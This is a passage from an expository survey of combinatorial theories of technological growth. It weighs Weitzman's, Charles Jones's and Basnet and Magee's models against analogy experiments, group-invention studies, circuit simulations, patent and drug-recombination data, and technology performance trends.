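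Charles Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most recipes at once. He cites the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream", and the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. He also notes that chess grandmasters often find the best move among a vast number of possible continuations. Only promising recipes would then need real work, and in the simplest version of his model each researcher has a constant number of these.

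Inventors clearly filter ideas, but this defence conflicts with another assumption of the model. To dismiss a recipe without testing it, a researcher must know something about similar recipes. In the model, productivities are independent, so a researcher who sees chicken ice cream fail learns nothing about fish ice cream. If similar recipes have similar productivities, as analogical transfer requires, researchers can filter, but the $2^N$ recipes no longer amount to $2^N$ separate chances of a breakthrough. Charles Jones leaves such correlations to later work and expects his result to hold if they weaken quickly as recipes become less similar.

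An intermediate possibility is that filtering works at first and then fails. Clancy describes a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl in which growth in the number of possibilities makes researchers less able to search them, so progress slows but never stops.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

If the workforce doubles once and then stays constant, growth becomes permanently faster in Tsur and Zemel's form of Weitzman's model, by 59 per cent with the output formula used earlier. In Charles Jones's model, productivity ends up higher but its growth does not stay faster. The US population has more than doubled since 1950 without a lasting rise in growth in output per person, which counts against Weitzman's model with a fixed cost per idea.

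The model would still work if the cost of an idea rose with $A$. If output is $AL$, where $L$ is the size of the workforce, and an idea costs $cA^{\theta}$, the steady growth rate equals the growth rate of the workforce divided by $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, the model predicts the same growth as the simplest version of Charles Jones's model, and both predict a constant number of useful ideas per researcher. Economists could not then distinguish the two models using national statistics on growth and research effort or the measured productivity of research.

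Measuring the age of the inventions that people build on would help to test the ageing model. If the $\gamma$ in Solé and colleagues' example applied to US inventors' patents, 500,000 later patents would reduce an old one to about a third of its original weight. That would have taken 12.5 years at the 1985 rate of patenting, but less than three at the 2019 rate. If the model is right, inventors should therefore be drawing on much more recent work than they did in the 1980s. Weitzman and Charles Jones make no such prediction, because age has no effect in their models. Charles Jones cites a finding by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that more than 80 per cent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. This suggests that whole technologies rarely become completely obsolete, though particular devices within them may.

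In Charles Jones's recipes model, if recipes' productivities are drawn from an exponential distribution, the best recipe beats the second best by 1 on average, so its percentage lead shrinks as productivity rises. If firms can charge only for their lead, the reward for inventing shrinks too. Jones acknowledges that this does not match the facts about profit margins and productivity, and that his model would need a separate explanation for them.

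The most direct evidence would come from a field that records its failures, including candidates that researchers rejected without testing. If the number of candidates per improvement rose steeply while the cost of each improvement stayed about the same, researchers would be filtering candidates as well as Charles Jones assumes. If the cost rose as fast as the number of candidates, the capacity to test them would be limiting progress.

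## Experiments on analogy, group invention and simulated inventors

Most models of combinatorial growth treat an attempt at invention as a random draw with some chance of success. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied what happens during an attempt by giving people problems that an idea from another field would solve, and by letting groups build new things out of old ones on a computer. Their results are relevant to Basnet and Magee's assumptions that every attempted pair of ideas has the same success probability $P$ and that everyone can use a new idea as soon as it exists.

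### Noticing an analogy is harder than using it

The best-known test uses a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

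In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a military story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined, so only small groups can pass safely. He divides his army and sends a group down each road so that they all arrive together.

In one experiment with 143 students, those who read a story were told that it might help. Of the students who read about the fortress, 76 per cent found the solution with converging rays, compared with 8 per cent of those who read no story. Only 49 per cent found it after reading a version in which the general divides his army in the same way for an impressive parade, so transfer was weaker when the two problems had less in common.

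Gick and Holyoak then tested what happens without a hint. They had 27 students memorise three stories, including the fortress story, as if for a memory test, and then gave them the tumour problem. They told 12 of the students that one of the stories might help, and 11 of those solved it (92 per cent). Only three of the 15 who got no hint did (20 per cent), although both groups remembered the story equally well. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the analogy.

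These groups were small, but later work suggests the same. According to Pedone's (2001) summary of the early experiments, about 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 per cent do so after reading one, and roughly another 50 per cent succeed after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) also support Gentner's point that people often fail to think of distant analogies on their own.

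In Basnet and Magee's model, an attempt starts with two ideas that an inventor has already paired, so a student who never thinks of the general doesn't count as a failed attempt. The hint supplies the pair, and the experimenters chose that pair because it works, so the 92 per cent success rate doesn't measure how often pairs work in general. The fall to 20 per cent shows how much less often people succeed when they have to find the pair themselves. If $P$ fell from 0.25 in the same proportion, the pool would grow less than a quarter as fast.

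Noticing an analogy may also get harder as the pool of ideas grows. In another experiment, 43 per cent of students who memorised only the fortress story solved the problem before any hint, compared with 20 per cent when the story came between two others. The difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$), or to the story's position rather than the number of stories. If a larger pool does make noticing harder, inventors with more ideas would need better ways of searching them just to keep $P$ constant.

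A poor analogy can also mislead. When Gick and Holyoak let 45 students devise their own plans for the general, 24 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 then proposed spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. That cannot work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

### Analogies that experts make at work

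In experiments, students have to remember a story the experimenter chose, whereas experts at work draw on everything they know. Kretz and Krawczyk (2014), in *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting*, recorded five meetings of a university economics reading group and counted 97 analogies in about seven hours. In most of them, the two things compared had no obvious surface resemblance, so experts do think of structurally similar cases without a hint.

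Kretz and Krawczyk also collected figures from earlier recordings and texts. The share of analogies from outside the speaker's or writer's subject varied enormously.

| Setting | Analogies from outside the subject |
|---|---|
| Microbiology laboratory meetings | 2% |
| Psychology laboratory meetings and talks | Less than 25% |
| Engineering design group | 45% |
| Economics reading group | 47% |
| Political articles for general readers | 77% |

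They suggest that the audience partly explains this, since specialists can follow comparisons from within their own field that general readers often cannot. Many of the economists' analogies illustrated a point rather than helping to invent anything. The counts also cannot give a success rate, because a recording does not capture the analogies that nobody noticed.

In *The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation*, Chan and Schunn (2014) studied the analogies that ten professional designers made while developing a hand-held thermal printer for children. Over two meetings, lasting more than three hours in total, the designers made 144 analogies and proposed 217 concepts. About 84 per cent of the analogies came from outside printing and graphics, perhaps partly because the design brief had asked the team to bring products that glide over contours.

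Chan and Schunn found that designers moved to less different ideas soon after a distant analogy, although many theorists think such analogies let designers leap to very different ones. Two engineering students rated how differently pairs of concepts worked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Concepts proposed soon after a distant analogy differed from the concept just before them by 2.6 points on average, compared with 3.3 for other concepts. But the odds that someone proposed a new concept were twice as high in stretches of talk that contained a distant analogy, and 88 per cent higher in the stretch that followed.

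In the model's terms, distant analogies accompanied more attempts, most of them close to earlier ones. The analogies may have prompted the extra concepts, or both may have been more common when the conversation was going well. The recordings also do not show which concepts would have worked, so they provide little evidence about $P$.

### Do distant ideas make better inventions?

Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, asked 71 roofers, 71 carpenters and 71 inline skaters for ways to improve their own and one another's safety gear. All three groups often leave the gear off because it is uncomfortable. Roofers' belts dig in, carpenters' masks make them sweat and skaters' kneepads restrict movement. Each person had up to five minutes on the telephone for each problem, and together they proposed 639 solutions. Experts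 in each field rated the solutions without knowing who had proposed them. Since everyone answered both as an insider and as an outsider, differences in ability between the groups cannot explain the results.

Outsiders' solutions were 0.17 standard deviations more novel than insiders' but 0.24 less useful. Both gaps were larger between skaters and craftsmen than between roofers and carpenters. The advantage in novelty came mostly from the most novel ideas. After adjustment for differences between participants, it was 0.03 at the 25th percentile of novelty and 0.41 at the 85th. A company that develops only the most original suggestions would therefore gain more from outsiders than the averages imply, if it can make those suggestions practical.

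Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources*, found that experts were less likely to choose concepts whose sources were further from the problem. They studied OpenIDEO, a website where people propose solutions to social and environmental problems and cite the posts that inspired them. Experts shortlisted 110 of 707 concepts in 12 challenges. Chan and colleagues used computer analysis of the wording to measure how far each cited post was from the problem. When a concept's sources were one standard deviation more distant on average, its odds of making the shortlist were about a third lower (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent lower).

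The two results are compatible, because the OpenIDEO experts judged novelty and usefulness together, while Franke and colleagues scored them separately and found opposite effects. Another reason, Chan and colleagues suggest, is that a roofer knows roofing well, whereas someone who cites a distant source may understand it only superficially. Their measure of distance, which is based on wording, also cannot easily distinguish a good distant analogy from an irrelevant post, because both can use very different words from the problem.

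Earlier experiments also produced conflicting results. Fu and Chan (2013) placed the examples from two experiments with apparently contradictory results on one scale of distance from the problem. Chan and colleagues report that this work favours a moderate distance. An example called "near" in one experiment may count as "far" in another, so a simple count of results for and against distant analogies is hard to interpret.

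Since $P$ counts only usable ideas, it is probably lower for distant pairs. A single $P$ is then an average that depends on which pairs inventors try, and it will fall if they use up the nearby pairs and have to try more distant ones. Distant successes might make up for this by being more important, but the model cannot represent that because every success adds exactly one idea to the pool.

### When sharing everything holds a group back

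In Basnet and Magee's model, delays in the spread of ideas can only slow growth. Derex and Boyd (2016) found in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* that groups can do better when their members see less of one another's work.

In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students looked for a cure for an imaginary virus by mixing six ingredients on a computer. The students worked in groups of six and could use successful mixtures as ingredients in later ones. The most powerful remedy required combining the final products of two separate paths of discovery, which *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* calls a "crossover event". In fully connected groups, all six students saw one another's results after each round. The other groups consisted of three pairs that, according to *Collective minds*,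 exchanged members twice during the experiment.

No fully connected group found the most complex remedies. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) gives the success rate for partially connected groups as 58 per cent. If half of the 24 groups worked under each condition, seven of the 12 partially connected groups succeeded. The chance that all seven successes would fall under the same condition by luck is about 1 in 220.

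Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to diversity. When everyone sees a good result, everyone tends to build on it, leaving the other path unexplored. Pairs that cannot see each other may follow different paths, and can combine what they have found when they exchange members. Basnet and Magee's simulated inventors never converge on one line of work, so sharing has no such disadvantage in their model. The size of the disadvantage also depends on the task. Derex and Boyd's best remedy required both paths, but students looking for a remedy at the end of a single path might well have found it faster by sharing everything.

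Separation helps only if it is incomplete. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, conclude from a computer model that an intermediate amount of separation leads to the most cultural accumulation. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that people with too many links converge on similar solutions, while people with too few cannot combine different ones. The same review describes a possible real-world example, the BaYaka hunter-gatherers of central Africa. They use 32 medicinal plants, but no one person knows them all, and knowledge passes between their camps only occasionally.

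The benefit of more links also depends on how researchers measure progress. In a simulation from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links always raised the highest level of development reached. But the average payoff was greatest at an intermediate number of links, and the number of different traits invented fell as links increased. Basnet and Magee measure progress by the number of ideas, which is closest to the number of different traits.

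In the same simulation, accumulation in fully connected populations rose with the logarithm of population size, so each doubling of the population increased accumulation by the same amount. Under Basnet and Magee's rules, doubling the number of attempts in a step would double the number of new ideas.

Access to an idea also requires more than seeing the product. In an earlier experiment, reported in Derex and Boyd's *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, players built virtual totem poles, which involved making tools to make other tools. Some players saw exactly which resources had gone into their teammates' items and could easily copy them. Others had to work out the missing combinations. This difference strongly affected how much a group accumulated. A device sold with its workings hidden may therefore give other inventors few new operating ideas to use.

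People can improve a device they don't understand. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment in which Derex and colleagues asked students to move weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each student had five tries and saw a video of the previous student's last two. Across 14 chains of five students, the average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour, against a maximum of 154. The students' understanding of why some arrangements worked better did not improve.

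This supports Basnet and Magee's distinction between know-how and knowledge of nature, although the students were adjusting one device rather than combining several. In another 14 chains, students also passed on written theories. Partly correct theories helped the next student improve the wheel but discouraged the search for further improvements, much as seeing a good remedy can lead a whole group to pursue the same approach.

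### Simulated inventors and their stepping stones

In 2006, W. Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak published a simulation in which a computer invents electronic circuits. Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, describe the program and rerun a modified version with several inventors.

The pool starts with one component, the NAND gate, which takes two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. In each trial, the program wires together between 2 and 12 components from the pool, partly at random. It then compares the circuit with a list of 16 goals, which range from simple logical operations to circuits that add binary numbers of up to eight digits. A circuit joins the pool if it meets a goal for the first time or comes close to doing so. If it uses fewer gates than an older circuit that does the same job,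 it replaces that circuit. The program discards all other new circuits.

The limit of 12 components makes intermediate inventions necessary. A standard circuit for adding eight-digit binary numbers takes about 70 NAND gates, so no single attempt can build it from bare gates. But a circuit that adds one digit and handles the carry takes only nine. Once the pool contains that circuit, a single attempt can build the larger adder by connecting eight copies in a row. Adding this one circuit to the pool thus raises the chance of inventing the adder from zero to above zero, a change that a constant $P$ cannot represent.

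Inventions in the simulation come in bursts. After the program finds a widely useful circuit, such as one for the logical operation AND or OR, many others soon follow. Then the uses of that circuit run out, and few inventions appear until the next important one. Suyama and Sato caution that they identified this pattern only after seeing the results.

Progress stops and starts here for a different reason than in Basnet and Magee's simulation, where it stalls for lack of new basic ideas. The NAND gate is the only basic component throughout, and growth resumes when the program finds another useful intermediate circuit. Under Basnet and Magee's rule that a derived idea may use each basic idea only once, a pool that starts with one basic idea can never grow. The circuits show how much that rule excludes, since copies of a single part are enough to build a machine that does arithmetic.

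Suyama and Sato varied the number of inventors from one to eight. The inventors worked separately in each trial and then pooled their circuits for the next. Each run stopped when it met all the goals or reached 100,000 trials.

| Number of inventors | Runs that met all 16 goals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 11 of 19 |
| 8 | 20 of 20 |

The table leaves out one run with four inventors, which ended in a memory error. Suyama and Sato conclude that larger groups invent faster, but not in proportion to their size. One reason is that no one can build complex circuits until the group has invented simple ones.

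The completion times suggest that the loss from adding inventors was small, at least between groups of four and eight. Assuming each inventor builds one circuit per trial, 11 of the 19 groups of four and 10 of the 20 groups of eight met every goal within 400,000 circuits. This roughly fits Basnet and Magee's assumption that new ideas rise in proportion to attempts. Sharing everything also did the simulated groups little harm, probably because the program chooses components partly at random and its inventors do not imitate one another as Derex and Boyd's students could.

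The simulation makes stepping stones easier to find than they may be in reality. Its goals include simple circuits as well as complex ones, and the pool also keeps circuits that come close to a goal. Real inventors have no such list of goals, so an intermediate device usually survives only if someone finds it useful in itself, long before anyone knows what it will make possible.

### The limits of short tasks

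Chan and colleagues point out that most laboratory studies of distant sources last between 30 minutes and an hour. Designers may have weeks or months to adapt an unfamiliar idea, so short experiments could underestimate how useful distant analogies are. These experiments may also overestimate success in general, because participants know their problem has a solution.

The experiments do not test whether inventive effort rises in proportion to the pool, which is the assumption that matters most for exponential growth. Derex and Boyd kept their groups at six people, and Suyama and Sato fixed the number of inventors in each run. A successful mixture or circuit did not make the group richer or attract more people to the work, as a successful invention can in an economy.

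Computer tasks could still help to measure how $P$ changes, because they can record every failed attempt. Researchers could let players build up a pool of hundreds of items and check whether the share of successful attempts rises or falls as the pool grows. This would measure how well people choose among a growing number of combinations, but not how many good combinations exist outside the game, because the programmer decides which ones work in it.

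## What patent records show about recombination

Unlike computer tasks, patents record real inventions. They cover more than two centuries but leave out failed attempts. They show how often inventors make new combinations and how fast the total number of inventions grows.

### How researchers count combinations

Patent examiners assign technology codes to each patent. Researchers treat each code as a component technology, and the set of codes on a patent as a combination. Youn and colleagues used a US classification with 474 broad classes, divided into about 161,000 codes. For example, code 505/160 covers the use of superconductors that work above 30 kelvin (−243 °C) for measuring or testing.

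Suppose five patents have the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E. They contain five different codes and four different combinations, because AB appears twice. Youn and colleagues also count a code that appears alone on a patent as a combination.

The codes describe only what is new in an invention, so they omit the familiar parts it also needs. When the US Patent Office adds a code, it relabels every earlier patent that fits. This keeps the codes consistent across two centuries, but it can make a code seem to date from long before anyone saw what it covers as a separate technology.

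Inventors patent fewer than half of their inventions, according to Clancy in *New Things Under the Sun*, and patents only weakly predict other measures of innovation. *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review) describes how IBM chose not to patent its method of wiring chips with copper, because a patent would have disclosed the details. Changes in the law can also raise or lower patent counts without any change in how much people invent. US courts, for example, made business methods easier to patent in 1998 and harder in 2014. A patent also doesn't show that anyone adopted the invention, as *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) points out.

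### New combinations kept coming as new codes became rare

The numbers of codes, combinations and patents grew together until about 1870. New codes then became much rarer, while combinations kept pace with patents. Youn and colleagues found that patents already covered about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, and that more than a hundred years of further invention added only about 7 per cent. Throughout the period, around 60 per cent of patents introduced a new combination and the rest reused an old one.

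New combinations have remained common since those data end. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) identifies 201,710 new pairs of codes in US patents from 2002 to 2022 that inventors later reused at least 20 times each.

The slowdown in new codes is probably smaller than it looks. Some of the early growth came from inventors rushing to patent technologies that already existed. Relabelling also makes codes appear to originate earlier. Taken literally, the figures mean that 93 per cent of the codes fit at least one nineteenth-century patent, even though the classification covers semiconductors and genetic engineering. Many codes must therefore be broad enough to fit very old devices, and some recent technologies may not have their own codes yet.

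The number of codes is also a poor measure of the number of basic ideas. Code 505/160 combines a natural effect, superconductivity, with one particular use. Another use of superconductivity could get a new code without involving a new basic idea, and the discovery of a major new effect might add only a few codes.

Even if the slowdown is real, it does not threaten growth in Basnet and Magee's model. The model requires at least one new basic idea in the time the pool of ideas takes to double for growth to stay steady, and the total number of US patents last doubled in about 35 years. The 11,000 codes added since the late nineteenth century amount to roughly 100 a year. If only one in a thousand marked a basic idea, a new one would still arrive about every ten years.

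The growth of patenting also slowed around 1870, but Youn and colleagues found that the gap between possible and patented combinations kept widening, because patents came to contain more codes. This counts against a shortage of basic ideas as the explanation for both slowdowns, since inventors who are short of basic ideas should be running out of untried combinations.

The 60 per cent figure is not an estimate of the success probability $P$, because patent records include only successful attempts. A patent that reuses a combination may still contain a new operating idea, such as a better version of an existing device. The share of new combinations may have stayed constant partly because patents now have more codes, and a longer list of codes is more likely to be unique even if the invention is no more original.

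Youn and colleagues also measured how often inventors combined technologies from different classes. They called a combination narrow if all its codes came from one class. Among patents with several codes, about half were narrow before 1930 and about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, but the share had returned to about half by the end of the data. The recent surge in patenting therefore did not come with a shift towards combinations across classes. Important inventions can also draw mostly on one class. The patent on recombinant DNA, for example, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class.

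### Which combinations prove useful

Some combinations are more promising than others, and inventors do not choose among them at random. Youn and colleagues found that inventors reuse old combinations far more often than they would by chance. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changes in patent language help predict which codes will appear together for the first time.

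In *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, Fleming (2001) found that unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness. He treated patent subclasses as components and judged familiarity from earlier patents, as *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) explains.

Unfamiliar combinations can be less useful on average than familiar ones and still produce breakthroughs more often if their usefulness varies more. Suppose the usefulness of familiar combinations follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while that of unfamiliar ones follows a normal distribution with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.3. About 0.7 per cent of unfamiliar combinations then score above 3, roughly five times the 0.13 per cent of familiar ones that do.

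Arts and Veugelers (2015), in *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention*, reached a different result for 26 years of US biotechnology patents. New combinations were more useful on average, more likely to be breakthroughs and less likely to fail. These were new combinations of components that inventors already knew well. The lower average usefulness that Fleming found may therefore come partly from inventors' inexperience with the components, although biotechnology may also differ from other fields.

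If experience with components matters, $P$ should be low for a newly discovered effect and rise as inventors learn to use it. But in Basnet and Magee's model, a new basic idea combines as easily as an old one.

### When science helps inventors search

In *Science as a map in technological search*, Fleming and Sorenson (2004) argue that science can lead inventors more directly to useful combinations, steer them away from hopeless ones and give them a reason to continue after failures. MIT Sloan Management Review gives examples of all three effects. Hewlett-Packard's engineers used the physics of superheated liquids to make a reliable inkjet printer after IBM, Xerox and others had spent millions of dollars without success. An engineer at Lord Corporation calculated that the fluids the company was testing for adjustable dampers could never be practical, so the company switched to magnetic fluids,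 which worked. David Wong of Eli Lilly had a theory of how brain cells absorb serotonin, so he kept studying a group of compounds related to the allergy drug Benadryl even though they had shown no promise. His work led to the antidepressant Prozac.

Science helps inventors most when components are tightly coupled, so that a small change in one strongly affects the others. In silicon, for example, an impurity of ten parts in a billion can change the electrical resistance more than 10,000-fold. An inventor who adjusts such a system by trial and error learns little from each failure, because the next small change may have a completely different effect. Trial and error is often enough when the parts work almost independently.

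Fleming and Sorenson's patent data support this pattern. Judged by citations, inventions that used science to combine coupled components were on average twice as important as those that recombined independent parts. That comparison does not isolate the effect of science, because the two groups also differ in whether their components were coupled. Clancy's *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain* reports that several other patent studies also find that science works as an imperfect map, although only a minority of new technologies rely on it directly.

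Scientific training may also help inventors combine ideas from different fields. Gruber, Harhoff and Hoisl (2012) found that inventors with a science degree were more likely than engineers to produce patents spanning several of 30 technological domains. The difference persisted throughout their careers. Studying science may teach people to see connections between fields, or people with broad interests may be more likely to study science.

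This evidence suggests that science has a role Basnet and Magee leave out. In their model, science only adds basic ideas, which raises the ceiling but makes no difference while the ceiling is far away. Science that works as a map raises $P$, which speeds up growth immediately. This second role is probably more important if untried combinations are as plentiful as the patent codes suggest. It could also change the type of growth, because if $P$ kept rising with scientific understanding, the pool's percentage growth rate would rise too, until $P$ reached its maximum of 1.

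### Recombination in allergy drugs

Drug molecules allow a more direct count of components. They contain functional groups, clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug acts in the body. Acetaminophen (paracetamol), for example, has two attached to a ring of carbon atoms. Software can identify the groups in any small molecule, so the count does not depend on a patent examiner's judgement.

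Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, used this method to ask whether recombination crowds out new ideas or sustains growth. The data cover 310 firms and their 13,786 patented anti-allergy drugs, which together contain 1,044 different functional groups. Most of the drugs never reached the market.

| Type of drug | 1990 | 2010 | Average, 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a functional group new to allergy drugs | 20% | 8% | 13% |
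| Combines known groups in a way new to the firm | 68% | 82% | 79% |
| Reuses one of the firm's own combinations | 12% | 10% | 8% |

If a combination must be new to the whole market, the average falls from 79 to 65 per cent. Part of the decline in new groups may come from the database, which has few drugs from before 1985, so a group that had appeared only in an unrecorded older drug would look new in 1990.

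New functional groups were rarer but more valuable. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, patents on those with a new group had a stock market value 183 per cent higher than patents on those that reused a combination. For drugs with a new combination, the premium was 73 per cent if the firm had used all the groups before and 95 per cent if it had taken some from other firms. Among drugs that never entered trials, patent value did not clearly differ by type.

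The number of known functional groups kept rising, but firms patented about 650 of these drugs a year throughout the period, so the stock of drugs grew roughly linearly. In Basnet and Magee's terms, either the number of attempts did not grow with the pool or a smaller share of them succeeded. Firms may also have moved their effort to other diseases, so this does not show that drug research as a whole grew linearly.

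To estimate how recombination affects growth, Teng built a model of competing firms and chose six of its parameters to match six industry figures. These included the share of drugs that combine a firm's own groups and the higher value of novel drugs. Teng then switched recombination off in the model. Because this experiment was simulated, its results depend on the model's assumptions as well as on the data.

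Growth in the model is proportional to the rate at which new products displace old ones. Without combinations of a firm's own groups, that rate falls by 30 per cent, from 0.099 to 0.069 a year. Those combinations had contributed 0.037, but other kinds of innovation increase by 0.007 when they are removed. Recombination therefore crowds out some other innovation in the model, but it adds about five times as much as it displaces.

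In a fuller version, Teng also switches off combinations that use other firms' groups. Growth then falls by 80 per cent in the short run and to zero in the long run. The long-run result follows largely from an assumption about duplicate discoveries. If the stock of known groups is $I$, the chance that a firm's next discovery is new to the market is

$$(1+I)^{-\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is a positive constant. This chance approaches zero as $I$ grows, so an economy that relied on discovery alone would have to stagnate. Recombination can sustain growth because Teng's firms never use up their combinations, whereas Basnet and Magee's inventors can reach a ceiling.

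### Fields that feed one another

Growth may also depend on which fields exchange ideas. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, sorted patents from 1980 to 2011 into 121 fields and more than 3,000 regions in 39 countries. They drew a link from one field to another if regions that specialised in the first tended to specialise in the second later. They kept only the links that were stronger than chance would explain, based on 1,000 randomised versions of the data.

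Loops of such links can produce exponential growth. Let $x$ and $y$ be the levels of activity in two fields. If only the first field feeds the second, then $dy/dt = x$, and a constant $x$ makes $y$ grow linearly. If the second also feeds the first, then $dx/dt = y$, and both soon grow in proportion to $e^t$. Longer loops also produce exponential growth. As in Basnet and Magee's model, past success leads to more activity, but here the feedback passes from one field to another.

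Napolitano and colleagues found a growing set of fields that reinforced one another. The set accounted for about 10 per cent of patents in the early 1980s and almost 80 per cent in the last decade of the data, when it contained just over half of the fields. At the start, the average field in the set had twice as many patents as the average field outside it, and by 2011 it had ten times as many. The average number of patents per field outside the set stayed roughly flat. The set was almost entirely chemistry at first, but electrical fields later became its most important part.

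The links do not prove that one field helped another. A strong university or a boom in electronics could have stimulated several fields in turn, and a field might join the set because it was already growing. The early data are also sparser, which makes real links harder to detect and could exaggerate the set's growth. Still, the flat output of fields outside the set is hard to explain if every idea combines equally well with every other.

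The loop model also predicts that more links will bring faster growth. The number of links within the set rose, but US patenting did not keep accelerating. The number of granted patents, counted by filing year, rose steadily from the mid-1990s and levelled off in the 2010s, according to *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (2025).

### Which attempt rule fits the counts?

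The US Patent Office has numbered its patents in a single series since 1836, so we can easily see how long each doubling of the total took. The table compares this record with two attempt rules, which both assume a constant success probability and are set to match the first doubling.

| Total US patents | Actual time | If attempts rise with the number of patents | If inventors try a fixed share of all pairs |
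|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 million (1911–1935) | 24 years | 24 years | 24 years |
| 2 to 4 million (1935–1976) | 42 years | 24 years | 12 years |
| 4 to 8 million (1976–2011) | 35 years | 24 years | 6 years |

The pair rule fails badly because it predicts that the total would have become infinite around 1959. Changes in patent law or in firms' habits could not explain an error that large.

Patent records even more clearly contradict the assumption that groups of every size succeed at the same constant rate. Each new item at least doubles the number of possible groups, so if patents are the items, each new patent would at least double the rate of patenting. If codes are the items instead, the 11,000 codes added since the late nineteenth century multiply the number of possible groups by $2^{11{,}000}$, yet the annual number of patents granted to US inventors rose less than fivefold between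 1915 and 2019.

The two-scale TAP equation also has this problem, despite its long exponential phase. In that model, the explosion follows soon after combinations become the main source of new items, but new combinations have made up about 60 per cent of US patents for two centuries without an explosion.

Basnet and Magee's rule fits better, though not closely, since the later doublings took much longer than 24 years. Comparing firms in Teng's data provides a separate check. If attempts rise in proportion to a firm's stock of ideas, a firm that knows 1 per cent more functional groups should patent about 1 per cent more drugs, or about 2 per cent more under the pair rule. Teng's estimates are close to 1 per cent and far from 2. The first is 1.07 per cent over the next five years (standard error 0.08), and the second is 0.88 per cent (standard error 0.25) after adjustment for the number of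 drugs the firm had already patented.

These results do not show that knowledge causes the extra attempts. Firms that know more functional groups may also have larger research budgets, and the industry's total output of allergy drugs stayed flat as its knowledge grew. Patent totals have a similar weakness because they count only successes. Inventors who tried every pair would produce the same totals as Basnet and Magee's inventors if the share of pairs that worked halved each time the pool doubled.

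## What performance trends show about the model

Patent counts measure how many inventions people make, but not how much devices improve. Basnet and Magee set out to explain how devices improve, so their model must include a step that turns ideas into performance. They measure performance as useful output per unit of some resource, such as the energy a battery stores per cubic metre.

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) covers 28 technological domains, including batteries, aircraft, milling machines, computer chips and MRI scanners. Performance in each has grown roughly exponentially, at continuous rates that range from 3 to 65 per cent a year. The slowest domain therefore doubles its performance about every 23 years, and the fastest about every 13 months. In the model, all 28 domains draw on one idea pool, which grows at a single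 rate $K$, so something about the devices themselves must explain the differences.

### From more ideas to better devices

A new idea often improves one part of a device but makes another part worse. Basnet and Magee took their treatment of this problem from *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009). In that paper's model, a device consists of components, each with its own cost, and changing one component affects $d$ components, including the one changed. In each attempt, the simulation picks a component, draws random new costs for all $d$ affected components and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

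Let $C$ be the device's cost relative to its starting cost. In the simplest version, the chance that $d$ random costs add up to less than the current total is proportional to $C^d$. A successful change lowers the cost by an amount proportional to $C$. With $m$ for the number of attempts and $B$ for a constant, this gives

$$\frac{dC}{dm} = -B\,C^{d+1}.$$

If performance $Q$ is the inverse of cost, the solution is

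$$Q = (1 + Bdm)^{1/d},$$

so after many attempts performance is proportional to $m^{1/d}$. Doubling performance then takes twice as many attempts if $d = 1$, but eight times as many if $d = 3$. The total number of components does not affect the exponent.

Basnet and Magee assume that each idea in the pool provides one attempt to improve a device, so $m = N$. They then add a second factor, which they call scaling. Performance often depends on a design variable $s$, such as the size of a furnace or transistor, and they assume $Q$ is proportional to $s^A$. A 1 per cent change in $s$ then changes performance by about $A$ per cent.

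Write $N_S$ for the ideas that engineers have successfully built into a device. The chain from the pool to performance is

$$\frac{d\ln Q}{dt} = \frac{d\ln Q}{d\ln s}\cdot\frac{d\ln s}{d\ln N_S}\cdot\frac{d\ln N_S}{d\ln N}\cdot\frac{d\ln N}{dt}.$$

The first term is $A$ and the last is $K$. Basnet and Magee set the second to 1, or to −1 if the device improves as $s$ shrinks, in which case $A$ is negative too and the signs cancel. They take the third to be $1/d$. For a domain $J$, the yearly improvement rate is therefore

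$$K_J = K\,\frac{A_J}{d_J},$$

with $A_J$ taken as positive. Since $A_J$ and $d_J$ are fixed for each domain, a pool that grows exponentially makes every domain improve exponentially.

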